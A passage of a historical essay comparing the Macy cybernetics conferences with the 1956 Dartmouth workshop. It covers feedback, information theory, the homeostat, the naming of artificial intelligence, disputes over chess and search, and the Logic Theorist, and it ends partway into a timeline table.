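The psychiatrists and psychologists in the group wanted a common measure of human desires, like price in a market. McCulloch answered with an imaginary organism whose six neurons formed three feedback chains. It could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale of value can produce those choices, because a scale that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. He therefore had an explicit mechanism in mind when he objected to Savage's theory of utility in 1951. The example shows that such an organism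 is possible, but not that real ones are like it. The group asked whether the pecking order of chickens contains similar circles and found that nobody had adequate data.

### From energy to information

In a feedback system, a faint signal can control a lot of power, as when the small current from a thermostat switches on a boiler. By 1948, according to McCulloch, the group had realised that the information about the result of an action mattered, not the energy that came back. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* states that "it was information that went around the circuit." This change created difficulties for Kubie, who had described neurosis in terms of Freudian energy at the first conference and set off a long argument.

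Shannon's theory measured information in bits. The amount of information in a message depends on how many possibilities it rules out and how likely each one was. A message that identifies one of eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the options, are enough to find the right one. If the options are not equally likely, the average is lower. For example, if one of the eight turns up half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, Shannon's formula, which adds up −*p* log₂ *p* for every option with probability *p*, gives about 2.4 bits. English is redundant in this sense, since a reader can often guess the next letter. Shannon presented his analysis of printed English to the group in 1950.

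Members could now measure quite different things in bits. McCulloch reported that speech probably conveys no more than ten bits a second, although producing a sound that listeners could not tell from speech takes a thousand. Two guests at the 1949 conference, von Foerster and the psychologist John Stroud, estimated the capacity of human memory by different methods, and their figures fell roughly between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ bits. Stroud assumed ten mental snapshots a second, with perhaps a thousand bits in each, which comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bits over seventy years. But the thousand bits were only an example, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is right.

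### Feedback in societies

The anthropologists described isolated communities that stayed stable through rules about kinship, hazing, praise and eating, and the group discussed these rules as negative feedback. Other participants applied the idea to market fluctuations, arms races, and how banter between boys or an encounter between roosters turns into a fight. An arms race is structured like a badly set thermostat, since each side's response makes the next one larger.

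Wiener saw that these examples were difficult to study because it is hard to tell which event in a loop is causing which. An investigator can look for correlations between one series of measurements and a delayed copy of another, but this takes long records, and he doubted that the social sciences had them. The physiologists could measure how strongly a reflex responds, but nobody proposed a way to measure how strongly a kinship rule does. Here the members shared the terms without the method that had made them useful. McCulloch recalls that the group eventually grew "so weary of far-flung uses of the notion of feedback" that it agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of that conference.

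In a 1976 interview, Mead and Bateson complained that Lewin had misunderstood feedback. He took it to mean telling a group afterwards what had happened, and they blamed him for spreading this sense internationally. They were a little unfair, because telling people about their results is feedback if they then change what they do. But his version leaves out the goal and the size of the correction.

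### Whether information includes meaning

In Shannon's theory, a message that picks one of eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, whether the options are railway platforms or diagnoses. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who was a guest at the eighth conference in 1951, wanted a theory that also covered what a message means to the person who receives it. His later collection, *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (MacKay, 1969), is mainly about how the brain uses information and how people exchange it.

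The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences treats this as part of a longer dispute between members interested in the carriers of thought and those interested in its content. The first group mostly prevailed. At the same conference Herbert Birch, who studied communication in animals, distinguished interaction from true communication, which he thought involved anticipation and intention. Rosenblueth and Bigelow attacked the distinction for relying on vague ideas about minds. Shannon's side had a good practical argument, because an engineer can measure the probabilities of messages without knowing anything about the reader, whereas MacKay's theory would need a description of the reader's state of mind, which no one could supply. But Shannon's measure did not address what many of the psychologists and anthropologists most wanted to know.

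At the 1950 conference, J. C. R. Licklider reported experiments on how much speech can be distorted before listeners stop understanding it, and the discussion afterward strayed as far as the speech of parrots. Shannon's paper at the same conference dealt with the statistics of text. Both papers concerned redundancy in communication, but the social scientists responded to Licklider's and the engineers to Shannon's.

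McCulloch later tried to relate the two approaches. MacKay counted "logons", roughly the number of independent features in a representation, and "metrons", the weight of evidence behind them. McCulloch reported that Shannon's kind of information was comparable to logons but not to metrons. This clarified the units but did not settle how either related to meaning.

### Whether the brain is digital

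An analog device represents a number by a continuous quantity, such as a voltage or a length. A digital device represents it by parts that each have a few stable states, like the wheels of a mechanical mileage counter. McCulloch explains that an analog error tends to affect only the last digits, so 7,352 might come out as 7,349, while a slipped wheel in a digital counter can turn 7,352 into 2,352. But adding a digit requires only one more wheel in the digital counter, while the analog device has to become ten times as precise.

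Gerard argued in 1946, and again in 1950, that the brain is much more analog than digital. This directly challenged McCulloch and Pitts, who modeled neurons as either on or off. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch described the nervous system as "par excellence a logical machine". Bateson sensibly asked the group to clarify the distinction. Even a digital computer runs on continuous voltages, and it counts as digital because its circuits settle into a few stable states. A brain could likewise be digital in how its cells signal and analog in the chemistry that affects them, so both sides could have been right about different things.

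Gerard had a broader complaint. A post to the Humanist Discussion Group quotes him as telling the members that they had begun in an "as if" spirit, in which anyone could try out an idea, but had then started to talk in an "is" idiom, presenting much the same ideas as facts. Articles in *Time* and elsewhere had prompted some of his concern. He also warned against relying on mathematical models that no one could check by experiment. Still, he said that the conferences had given him more new ideas than any similar experience.

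One argument about the brain was resolved. In a 1949 message to the sixth conference, von Neumann calculated that the brain has too few neurons to account for human abilities, and he suggested that some of the work must happen in the chemistry inside each cell. This pleased the physiologists, while McCulloch defended his own model. The debate ended when Pitts showed that the calculation was invalid, though von Neumann could still have been right about the chemistry. Unusually for the series, both sides accepted the same way of deciding the question.

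### Gestalt psychology and psychoanalysis

At the first conference, the psychologist Heinrich Klüver told the group that psychology had no good explanation of how the brain perceives form. People recognise a square at any distance and a tune in any key, although the signals from their eyes and ears are different each time. Köhler proposed that electrical fields form across the cortex and take on the structure of what a person sees. McCulloch and Pitts thought that networks of neurons compute something that stays the same across these different signals. For example, the chords C-E-G and G-B-D both have intervals of four and three semitones, so a network that responds to those intervals will respond to both chords.

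McCulloch objected that Köhler's fields would have to spread over areas of cortex that are not anatomically continuous. But in 1950 Klüver criticised both theories as too abstract to help explain how people see. At the last conference, McCulloch reported strong arguments against his and Pitts's own account of how we recognise shapes and chords, and he good-naturedly accepted that others had refuted it. Their theory deserves credit for being refutable, but the mathematicians who had been so hard on Köhler in 1947 did not have the answer either.

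The group had more reason to take psychoanalysis seriously than its reception suggests. McCulloch credits Kubie with first suggesting that the central nervous system contains closed loops. Kubie also proposed that a repeating process in such a loop lies at the core of every neurosis. McCulloch and Pitts used the same kind of circuit to model memory, and it made compulsive repetition look like a problem that a physiologist might study.

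The group never agreed on how to test the idea. McCulloch pointed out that frontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, had helped some obsessive patients at least for a time, as one would expect if it had broken a loop. But such a crude operation has many other effects. At the 1950 conference, Pitts said he could find no coherent theory in psychoanalysis, and Bateson said he could find no objectivity in it. A year later, Rosenblueth dismissed as nonsense the idea that an unconscious mental event could leave a memory. This was an odd position for him to take, because the study of behaviour he had recommended in 1943 could easily include an event that changes what someone later does without the person being able to report it.

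### What the homeostat learned

Ashby tested the same approach on a machine in his talk at the ninth conference, in 1952. His homeostat had four units, each of which had a pivoting magnet on top and sent current to the other three. A magnet's central position represented health, and a swing of 45 degrees represented death. When a magnet swung that far, a switch changed the unit's connections to another of 25 preset arrangements, which Ashby had chosen from a table of random numbers. The four units together had 390,625 (25⁴) possible combinations. The machine kept changing its connections until all four magnets returned to the centre and stayed there. Ashby argued that a ship's engineer who keeps a row of dials within limits faces the same problem, as does an animal that keeps itself alive.

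*Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) reproduces much of the discussion. Hutchinson, the ecologist, doubted that simple animals search in this way. Bigelow said that the homeostat might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what", and asked why finding a solution should count as learning. Ashby asked in reply whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow agreed that it does, and Ashby said that the same is true of the homeostat.

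This was a fair reply by the definitions of the 1943 paper, which Bigelow co-wrote. Bigelow also had a fair answer. If someone keeps banging a box that has a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom, the ball will eventually fall out, and by Ashby's standard the box has learned. Pitts thought the homeostat "a bit better than that", and it was, but the example shows that a change in behaviour is not enough to show learning. One would also want the machine to keep what it had found and use it again, which the homeostat could not do.

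Malapi-Nelson describes the audience as coming round to Ashby almost at once, which fits Pitts and McCulloch better than Bigelow. Pitts agreed that the homeostat was a learning device, and McCulloch argued that it learned in the same sense as Shannon's maze-running mechanical mouse. Ashby called the talk "highly successful" in his diary, but also noted that Bigelow had been very insistent that a random search had no advantage over a systematic one. Savage had made a similar criticism of MacKay the year before, when MacKay suggested that machines might use random strategies to reason from evidence.

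### Von Neumann's letter to Wiener

A description of the homeostat's outward behaviour did not satisfy Bigelow or the zoologist J. Z. Young, who said that the machine showed no change of state. Von Neumann had raised a similar concern in a letter to Wiener in November 1946, soon after the second conference. According to Malapi-Nelson, he had been troubled for most of that year but hesitated to write until he had an alternative to offer.

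Von Neumann thought the brain was perhaps the most difficult subject they could have picked. McCulloch, Pitts and the mathematician Alan Turing had made great progress, but he wrote that the situation after absorbing their work was "rather worse than better than before". They had shown that some network can carry out any task that can be described exactly. That result is so general that an exact description of what a brain does reveals nothing about which network does it. To find out, one would have to study the cells themselves, and their complexity was overwhelming. He compared studying the brain with the methods of neurology to studying ENIAC, an early electronic computer, with no tool more delicate than a fire hose.

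A simpler nervous system would not solve the problem. An ant has far fewer neurons than a person, but researchers know less about how its nervous system goes wrong, have more trouble studying its chemistry, and cannot ask it questions. Von Neumann therefore proposed to drop nervous systems and begin with viruses, which reproduce themselves. He wanted to understand a virus as an engineer understands a detailed drawing of a machine, down to "every individual nut and bolt". He guessed that a locomotive has tens of thousands of parts, which people can manage, and hoped that a virus would be no more complex.

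Von Neumann's proposal was nearly the reverse of the 1943 programme, which had left out the parts so that animals and machines could share one description. He wanted to choose the simplest thing that has the property in question and account for all of it. He wrongly believed that viruses move towards food, but the strategy was good, and molecular biologists, including Delbrück, made great progress by studying viruses that infect bacteria. Nothing certain is known about Wiener's response. The two men soon became more distant, but Malapi-Nelson does not blame the letter alone.

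The Macy group kept its focus on the brain. In 1952 the radiologist Henry Quastler proposed applying cybernetics to processes inside cells, but he drew little interest. Von Neumann continued to stress the scale of the difficulty, and in his 1948 talk *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* he put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at about 10¹⁰.

### McCulloch's points of agreement

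At the final conference, McCulloch tried to say what the group had agreed on since 1946. He began by conceding that "our consensus has never been unanimous". He thought the members' chief achievement was that they understood each other somewhat better and could now "fight fair in our shirt sleeves". He then went through the topics on which he believed most members agreed. Some of his points look less settled when compared with the record of the discussions.

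| Topic | McCulloch's account in 1953 | Disagreement during the series |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Information matters, not energy | Little about the principle; Wiener doubted that social data were good enough |
| Nerve cells | They must act in discrete steps to carry so much information | Gerard, in 1946 and 1950 |
| Perception | The brain computes what stays the same; Gestalt fields do not help | Köhler, in 1947; Klüver thought both theories too abstract |
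| Information | A signal makes the receiver select from a set of possibilities | MacKay, in 1951, wanted to include meaning |
| Learning | At first, a change in the probability of moving from one state to another | Bigelow and Young, in 1952 |

McCulloch was a party to several of these disputes, and his summary reflects that. He says that as chairman he deliberately gave the floor to whoever looked unhappy, because it kept everyone alert, and that members who understood and agreed left no trace in the transcript. The printed proceedings therefore probably overstate the group's disagreements, though his summary probably understates them.

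Whitaker traces circular causality, feedback and the account of purpose to the 1942 meeting, and thinks the conferences added only the name and some allusions to information theory. He also points out that the mathematicians and psychologists who attended remained mathematicians and psychologists. At the other extreme, *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world* credits the Macy group with the birth of a new science that defined problems common to an anti-aircraft gun and a frog catching a fly. Aspray (1985), in *Scientific Conceptualization of Information*, also describes a serious attempt to unify several fields around a mathematical idea of information, but he attributes it to a network of people who met on many occasions, including a conference that Wiener and von Neumann organised in Princeton in 1944. His account therefore supports crediting the wider movement more than the Macy series.

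Dupuy divided the ten conferences into units, each consisting of roughly one presentation and the debate that followed. The American Society for Cybernetics lists 54 of these units. Seventeen were about whether a logical machine is a good model of the brain and the computer, and four were about information theory. Nearly two-fifths of the units were therefore on subjects that do not appear in Whitaker's list of what people learned in 1942, so the content of cybernetics changed more than he acknowledges. His account of where the ideas came from is better supported, since McCulloch and Pitts had published their model before the first conference and Shannon developed his theory outside the group.

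The members shared a method when they had something to calculate or measure, as in the work on reflexes, the redundancy of speech and the number of neurons in the brain. Most of those who did this work were mathematicians, engineers or physiologists. Bavelas, who ran experiments on communication in small groups, was the clearest exception among the social scientists. In the discussions of neurosis, kinship and arms races, the group shared little more than a vocabulary. The vocabulary was useful because it suggested comparisons that someone might later test, but it also made untested comparisons sound like findings. McCulloch seems to have felt this too. He ended by hoping that, by the close of the session, the members would agree to use the terms "quantity of information" and "negentropy" very sparingly.

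## How the Dartmouth workshop defined artificial intelligence

By 1953 the Macy group had tried out a set of concepts on brains, machines and villages. McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon (1955) started instead from machines they wanted to build. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they set out to find how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer, but they did not say what would count as an advance.

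### The conjecture and the definition

The four organisers based the workshop on the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The claim about machines was fairly safe, because Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that some machine can carry out any task that someone can describe exactly. It was doubtful whether anyone could write such a description of, for example, how a child learns what a dog is. But because the conjecture claimed only that this was possible in principle, a failure to describe something in 1956 would not disprove it.

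In 1946 von Neumann had complained to Wiener that the result of Turing, McCulloch and Pitts was too general to reveal how the brain works. The same generality helps someone who wants to build a thinking machine, because any program that works is good enough.

Histories often quote the best-known definition of AI from Dartmouth along with the conjecture. It describes the artificial intelligence problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". Grace Solomonoff quotes it too, but notes that it is missing from Ray Solomonoff's copy of the proposal. The definition comes from a mailing list attached to some copies. The list includes people who "participated in or visited" the summer project, so McCarthy must have sent it out, with the definition, after the workshop. It has 47 names, as many as the list he sent Ray after the workshop, and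 is probably the same document.

McCarthy judged a machine by its outward behaviour, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had in 1943. Their paper also proposed a mechanism, feedback, which McCarthy's definition lacks. His definition also depends on what people are willing to call intelligent. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in her head seems clever, and computers could already do this multiplication in 1955, but nobody at Dartmouth thought that artificial intelligence had been achieved.

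Edmund Berkeley, an early populariser of computers, had taken the opposite view in 1949. He counted any machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* describes AI as a retreat from this position, because its founders reserved the word "thinking" for tasks that were hard to program. As a result, once programs play chess well, people tend to decide that chess never needed intelligence and stop counting it as AI.

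### Seven topics

The organisers listed seven aspects of the problem and were frank about how little anyone knew of most of them.

| Topic | What the organisers wanted to know | State of the work in 1955, by their account |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic computers | How to write programs that make full use of existing machines | Machines may be too slow and small, but the lack of programs matters more |
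| Language | Whether much of thought is the manipulation of words by rules | Nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples |
| Neuron nets | How to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts | Partial results; more theory needed |
| Size of a calculation | How to measure whether a calculation is efficient | Partial results by Shannon and McCarthy |
| Self-improvement | How a machine might improve itself | Some schemes worth further study |
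| Abstractions | How a machine might form abstractions from sensory data | A few types clearly defined, others less so |
| Randomness and creativity | Whether guided randomness separates creative from merely competent thinking | An attractive but "clearly incomplete" conjecture |

The first topic includes the idea that the key to making thinking machines was to program computers, not to build special machines. McCarthy (1989) writes in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to emphasise this publicly, and that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay did not think in those terms. Turing did, in a 1950 article, but when McCarthy asked a panel of pioneers around 1979 who had read it early in their work, nobody had.

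The fourth topic is the most exact. A problem is well defined if there is a mechanical test of whether a proposed answer is right. For example, it is easy to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone who has only 8,633 can eventually find its factors by trying every possible divisor in turn. The organisers called this method inefficient and said that ruling it out would require a theory of how complex different calculations are. The other six topics have no comparable test of success.

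### Four separate plans

The typescript of the Dartmouth proposal is seventeen pages long, and only the first five describe the joint project. The rest cover the four organisers' qualifications and interests. *AI Magazine* left out their research plans when it published the proposal in 2006, so readers of that version see a more unified project than the Rockefeller Foundation did.

Shannon proposed two subjects. The first was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. If three relays each give the wrong answer one time in ten, independently, and the machine takes the majority answer, it will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, provided the part that counts the votes never fails. Shannon wanted to know how much duplication of this kind a machine needs. The second was to design a series of artificial environments, each with a brain model suited to it. He remarked that people who discuss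 mechanised intelligence usually think of proving theorems, writing music or playing chess, but he proposed to begin with environments that were simple and indifferent to the machine.

Minsky had been studying machines that learn by trial and error. Such a machine learns slowly in a complicated environment unless it can form abstractions, both from what it senses and from the changes its actions cause. He hoped that pairing these two kinds of abstraction would lead the machine to build an internal model of its surroundings. It could then try out solutions in the model before trying them in the world, and an observer might call its behaviour imaginative. He expected to be nearly ready to program such a machine by the summer.

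Rochester asked how a machine could be original. Following the psychologist Kenneth Craik, he supposed that people think by running small models of the world in their heads, and that when no reasonable approach solves a problem, they have to change the model in a way that looks unreasonable. He thought pure chance would not help, because he expected a computer that executed a random instruction once in every 10,000 steps to produce chaos and then halt. He noticed that a computer's error is as likely to spoil the most significant digit as the least, whereas a sleepy or feverish person says things that almost make sense. He suggested that small errors in the brain might introduce randomness in just the right way.

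McCarthy wanted to invent an artificial language. He thought that trial and error applied directly to sensations and movements would never produce very complicated behaviour, and that people achieve such behaviour by using language to form and test conjectures. Existing logical languages were too long-winded for this. His language would allow arguments as short as those in English and let a machine refer to its own progress on a problem.

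Although their plans covered different subjects, Minsky, Rochester and McCarthy all started from the observation that blind trial and error takes too long, and each proposed a different way to guide it. But they did not present this as their common problem, and each had a favourite solution before the summer began.

### Why McCarthy chose the name

McCarthy's reasons for the name "artificial intelligence" go back to 1952, when he and Shannon began to invite contributions to the collection that became *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title that would not seem arrogant, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy recalls that many of the papers seemed "pedestrian". In his 2006 account of the workshop, he complains instead that too few of them dealt with making machines behave intelligently. Both faults gave him reason to want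 a bolder name for the summer project, and he says in both accounts that he wanted to nail the flag to the mast.

He gave a further reason in his 1989 review. He wanted to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback "seemed misguided" to him, and to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

All of these explanations are recollections from more than thirty years later. The proposal does not explain the name, but it is consistent with these accounts. It credits Pitts and McCulloch with work on neuron nets but never mentions cybernetics or Wiener. Wiener is also missing from the list of 47 people interested in the AI problem, although McCulloch, Ashby, Bigelow and MacKay are on it. McCarthy seems to have wanted distance from Wiener and the word "cybernetics" more than from the people associated with them.

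McCarthy's description of cybernetics was not quite fair, since the Macy group spent much of its time on digital models of the brain. But Wiener's book had made feedback the best-known part of the subject, and McCarthy, a young mathematician with no reputation in the field, had good reason to worry about who would dominate the conversation. According to Chao and Aggarwal's (2006) notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he was still advising people to avoid the word "cybernetics" at an anniversary panel.

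Grace Solomonoff (2026) says in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly for its neutrality. The name stated a bold aim without specifying a method, so researchers could accept it whether they preferred logic, probability or artificial neurons. Newell and Simon did not accept it at first and continued to call their work "complex information processing" for some years. Their colleague Edward Feigenbaum pointed out at the same panel that this label covered human as well as artificial thinking.

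### What the definition left out

McCarthy insists that he and his colleagues considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. In his view, they created AI as a branch of computer science rather than psychology, and Newell and Simon were the only participants who studied how people behave. He advises historians to read the proposal if they want to know what its authors had in mind.

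The proposal only partly supports McCarthy's account, which describes his own intentions better than the group's. Rochester described two ways to make a machine original. One was to find out how the brain does it and copy that, and the other was to write programs for a class of problems that need originality. He said he had put most of his effort into the first. He had also simulated networks of neurons on IBM's computers to test Donald Hebb's theory of how the brain forms concepts. Psychology was therefore present at the start, and the later mailing list included the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Duncan Luce.

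The social sciences are a clearer omission. The work of Mead, Bateson and Lazarsfeld would not have fit any of the seven topics, which all concern a single machine or a single mind. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro names two main concerns of the early cyberneticians: the resemblance between computers and brains, and systems that combine people with machines. The Dartmouth organisers took up only the first.

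In a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the computer scientist Michael Jordan contrasts McCarthy's emphasis on logic with Wiener's interest in statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control. The contrast is reasonable for the two men but applies less well to the Dartmouth proposal, in which Shannon planned to extend information theory and Rochester wanted controlled randomness.

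The organisers also did not ask what effects a thinking machine might have, or how its makers would keep it working towards their purposes, even under the heading of self-improvement. Ray Solomonoff had raised a similar concern as an undergraduate in Chicago, when he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics. Nobody responded, and at Dartmouth he too worked on how to build a thinking machine.

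### The search for a group project

In March 1956 Minsky predicted that by the time the project began, the participants would have reached "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters" and would waste little time on such trivialities. But one afternoon that summer they had to look up "heuristic" (a rule of thumb that often helps to solve a problem but is not certain to) in the mathematics department's dictionary. Ray Solomonoff's papers include seven different proposals for what to work on.

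McCarthy tried several times to narrow the subject. In May he told Morison that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, although this might change when everyone met. By the fifth week, according to a report by More that Hertog quotes, he had become more interested in "writing a program that will write programs". On 7 August he asked the group about chess, possibly on IBM's new 704 computer, and Ray Solomonoff noted each person's reaction.

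| Person | Reaction to chess |
|---|---|
| McCarthy | "Still strong for chess" |
| Bigelow | Tolerant of chess or any other approach; not very optimistic about how good thinking machines could be in a few years |
| Shannon | Interested in chess, but not enthusiastic about its relevance to the AI problem |
| Selfridge | Did not think chess was so great, but would go along with McCarthy |
| Samuel | Thought checkers would be as good, but seemed unsure how to get learning out of either |
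| Rochester | Preferred problems from a textbook on probability; would go along if there was nothing better |
| Minsky | "Very much against chess"; wanted more interest in his own approach, based on geometry |

Chess had advantages as a joint project. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon had shown that a few exact facts, such as where the pieces stand and whose turn it is, completely describe a position. The game involves no chance apart from the choice of who moves first, and anyone can judge a chess program's result. Shannon was still lukewarm about the idea, which fits his 1955 plan to begin with simple environments and leave chess for later.

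Only Minsky firmly opposed a group project on chess. Three others were willing to go along or at least tolerant, but nobody except McCarthy wanted to work on chess, and no group project followed. The poll also came late, on the Tuesday of the eighth week, with eight working days left in the workshop, so even a unanimous vote would have produced little more than a plan.

McCarthy later blamed the workshop's difficulties mainly on the participants having their own research agendas, saying they "weren't much deflected from them". Rochester had unintentionally defended this behaviour in the proposal. He argued that when many scientists attack a hard problem, they can avoid duplicating one another's work by choosing their approaches partly at random, whereas dividing the problem up systematically would take "impossibly detailed communication". The two-month meeting was supposed to make detailed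 communication possible, but this depended on participants staying, and not all of them did.

McCarthy, who in 1955 had hoped for a breakthrough from ten people working together, eventually came to a view similar to Rochester's. At the 2006 panel he said that human-level AI was more likely to come from individual basic research than from programmes recommended by committees, and that none of his own work had been on a topic a committee suggested. He proposed fellowships for young researchers instead, and guessed that one in twenty would make a breakthrough.

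### Why search was so difficult

A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each, so a program that looks ahead one move by each side must consider about 900 sequences. After two moves by each side, there are 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. A fifth move raises the total to 24.3 million, and a sixth raises it to 729 million. A computer thirty times faster can therefore look only one move further ahead in the same time.

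Ashby's homeostat had the same difficulty, since a fifth unit would have raised its number of combinations from 390,625 to nearly 9.8 million. When Ashby spoke on 23 July, Ray Solomonoff noted Ashby's fascination with the idea that a table of random numbers can supply everything one wants, leaving selection as the only problem. McCarthy believed the only real problem was how to speed up the search. According to the notes, Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about how to do it.

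McCarthy had a general argument for this view as well as the example of games. He held that solving any mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce the desired output. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the machine, but there are about a million candidates if the input is a string of 20 binary digits, and about a trillion if it has 40.

McCarthy found one good way to reduce the work in chess, a method now called alpha-beta pruning. On 8 August Alex Bernstein of IBM described the chess program he was writing, and McCarthy recommended the method to him, but Bernstein was not convinced. Suppose the program has found that move A leads at worst to an even position. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook. It can drop B without examining the other 29 replies, because the opponent already has a way to make B worse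 than A. The program always chooses a move as good as the one a full search would choose. If it considers the best moves first, it evaluates only 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves, so it still needs a rough way to tell which moves are good. A program could also consider only the seven most promising moves at each step, which leaves 2,401 sequences, but it may discard the best move. Both methods require judgement about chess, and the participants disagreed about whether such judgement would be useful for anything else.

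### Depth or breadth

Most of the participants wanted to work intensively on one limited domain, such as checkers (Samuel), chess (Bernstein), or plane geometry (Minsky). Ray Solomonoff wanted to work "litely" on many problems that people can solve, to find out what the problems have in common. He objected that a program built around one set of logical rules would learn only about those rules, which would probably not help it with trigonometry. He also thought that researchers were exaggerating the difficulties specific to their own problems and neglecting those that all problems share.

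Solomonoff's objection was a good one, but the others also cared about generality. He noted that Samuel was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". Minsky planned to study the rules of thumb that help with geometry and eventually to generalise about them, so that a machine could invent new ones. In a paper written that July, Minsky said he intended his machine to handle much broader classes of problems than logic, and Solomonoff wrote in the margin that it seemed "suitable mainly for well-defined problems". Both men wanted a general thinking machine, but they disagreed about whether to start with general principles or hope to extract them from a hard problem.

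Years later Solomonoff suggested that researchers also preferred hard problems because a program that does something difficult impresses the people who pay for research, while one that does many easy things does not. He called this the "demo to sponsor" problem. At the end of the summer he had conceded that his colleagues might eventually invent a thinking machine "simply by working more and more interesting special problems".

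The participants also differed over how exact an idea had to be before it was worth discussing. Bigelow and McCarthy distrusted vague talk that someone hoped to turn into a program later. Minsky was happy to start with intuitive ideas and make them more concrete in stages, and Rochester and perhaps More leaned the same way.

### Deduction or probability

Most people at Dartmouth were working on deduction, in which conclusions must be true if the premises are. Grace Solomonoff describes Ray Solomonoff as the only one who concentrated entirely on induction using probability. Induction generalises from examples, and its conclusions are at best probable.

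Solomonoff set out his approach in *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), which he circulated during the workshop. The machine was to learn from worked examples by finding patterns in arrays of symbols and using the patterns to predict what belonged in a new array. When Solomonoff first presented the idea, on 10 July, Shannon suggested simulating it by hand. McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take. Minsky was willing to add any special-purpose mechanism that proved useful. Solomonoff strongly disliked this because he wanted one general method.

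McCarthy thought that probabilistic methods in general "would blossom into too much space". A machine that considers many possible explanations, each with its own probability, has far more to examine than one that follows a single chain of logic. Solomonoff answered that a machine without probabilities could "be seriously disturbed forever by one ill-conceived example". Suppose a machine is given 60 cases that fit a rule and then one that does not. If it treats the rule as true without exception, the one case refutes the rule, even if someone recorded that case wrongly. If it instead tracks how often the rule holds, its estimate falls from 100 to about 98 per cent.

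McCarthy and Solomonoff had each identified a real drawback of the other's method. McCarthy's objection was more pressing given the computers of 1956, but Solomonoff's was more important for any machine that had to learn from the world, where examples are often wrong. Selfridge partly sided with Solomonoff. He thought deductive logic was "rather useless" for certain machines and, unlike McCarthy, he thought learning required some statistics.

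They helped each other despite the dispute. When Solomonoff asked McCarthy about predicting a long sequence, McCarthy told him to imagine opening a door in an old house and finding a computer that was printing out exactly that sequence. He asked whether Solomonoff wouldn't bet that the next symbol it printed would be right. Solomonoff thought the idea might work, although it came from the person most sceptical of his approach. It let him think about prediction in terms of programs that could have produced the data.

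### A goal compared with a set of concepts

Communications of the ACM describes early AI as a general goal that researchers could pursue in many ways. Minsky and Solomonoff, for example, both wanted to build a thinking machine, but they did not need to agree on how thinking works. Members of the Macy group, by contrast, shared a few concepts, chiefly feedback and information, and each decided what to apply them to. Mead could use feedback to describe a village without wanting to build anything.

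The Dartmouth definition affected what people argued about. At the Macy conferences they often disputed whether a term applied, as when Bigelow asked why the homeostat's behaviour should count as learning. At Dartmouth they mostly disputed what to try first and what it would cost. Such disputes are easier to settle by experiment, because someone can write the checkers program and see whether it improves. But a better checkers program does not show whether checkers was the right place to start, and the definition did not help answer that question.

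Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* credits the meeting with separating AI from related efforts and defining its main areas of work. The name helped with the separation, but the claim about areas of work fits the summer's conversations better than the proposal. In 1963, Feigenbaum and a colleague edited an influential collection for students that organised the field around game playing, theorem proving, language, pattern recognition, learning and decision making. The proposal's seven topics in 1955 included neither games nor theorem proving, but by August 1956 several participants were working on one or the other.

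## What the meetings produced and what was already under way

The Dartmouth organisers had hoped that working together would produce a significant advance, but McCarthy concluded in *The Dartmouth Conference* that "there was no real joint work". People already working on thinking machines mostly kept their previous approaches, and people who worked mainly on other problems did not switch. He listed the few scientific results he could recall and called them meagre, though perhaps no more meagre than the results of many conferences.

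Ray Solomonoff was blunter at the time. In a summary that Grace Solomonoff reproduces, he wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive". The first benefit he listed, which he marked "very important", was that he had written a report and had copies made. He had also met some interesting people and "got idea of how poor most thought in this field is". The only two ideas he listed were that search might be an important problem and that his colleagues might reach a thinking machine by working on special problems. Trenchard More was happier with his three weeks and named at least eleven people who had influenced him.

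These are verdicts on the summer as a whole. Asking whether each result depended on the meeting is more informative.

### The Logic Theorist

The Dartmouth workshop contributed nothing to the most advanced program discussed there, the Logic Theorist. Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw wrote it to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, trace the program's history and run its original code. By their account, Newell began writing a chess program after hearing a talk by Selfridge in 1954, two years before the workshop, and Simon and Shaw joined him.

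| Date | Logic Theorist | Dartmouth workshop |
|---|---|---|
| October 1955 | The group tries geometry, then switches to logic | The Rockefeller Foundation is considering the proposal |
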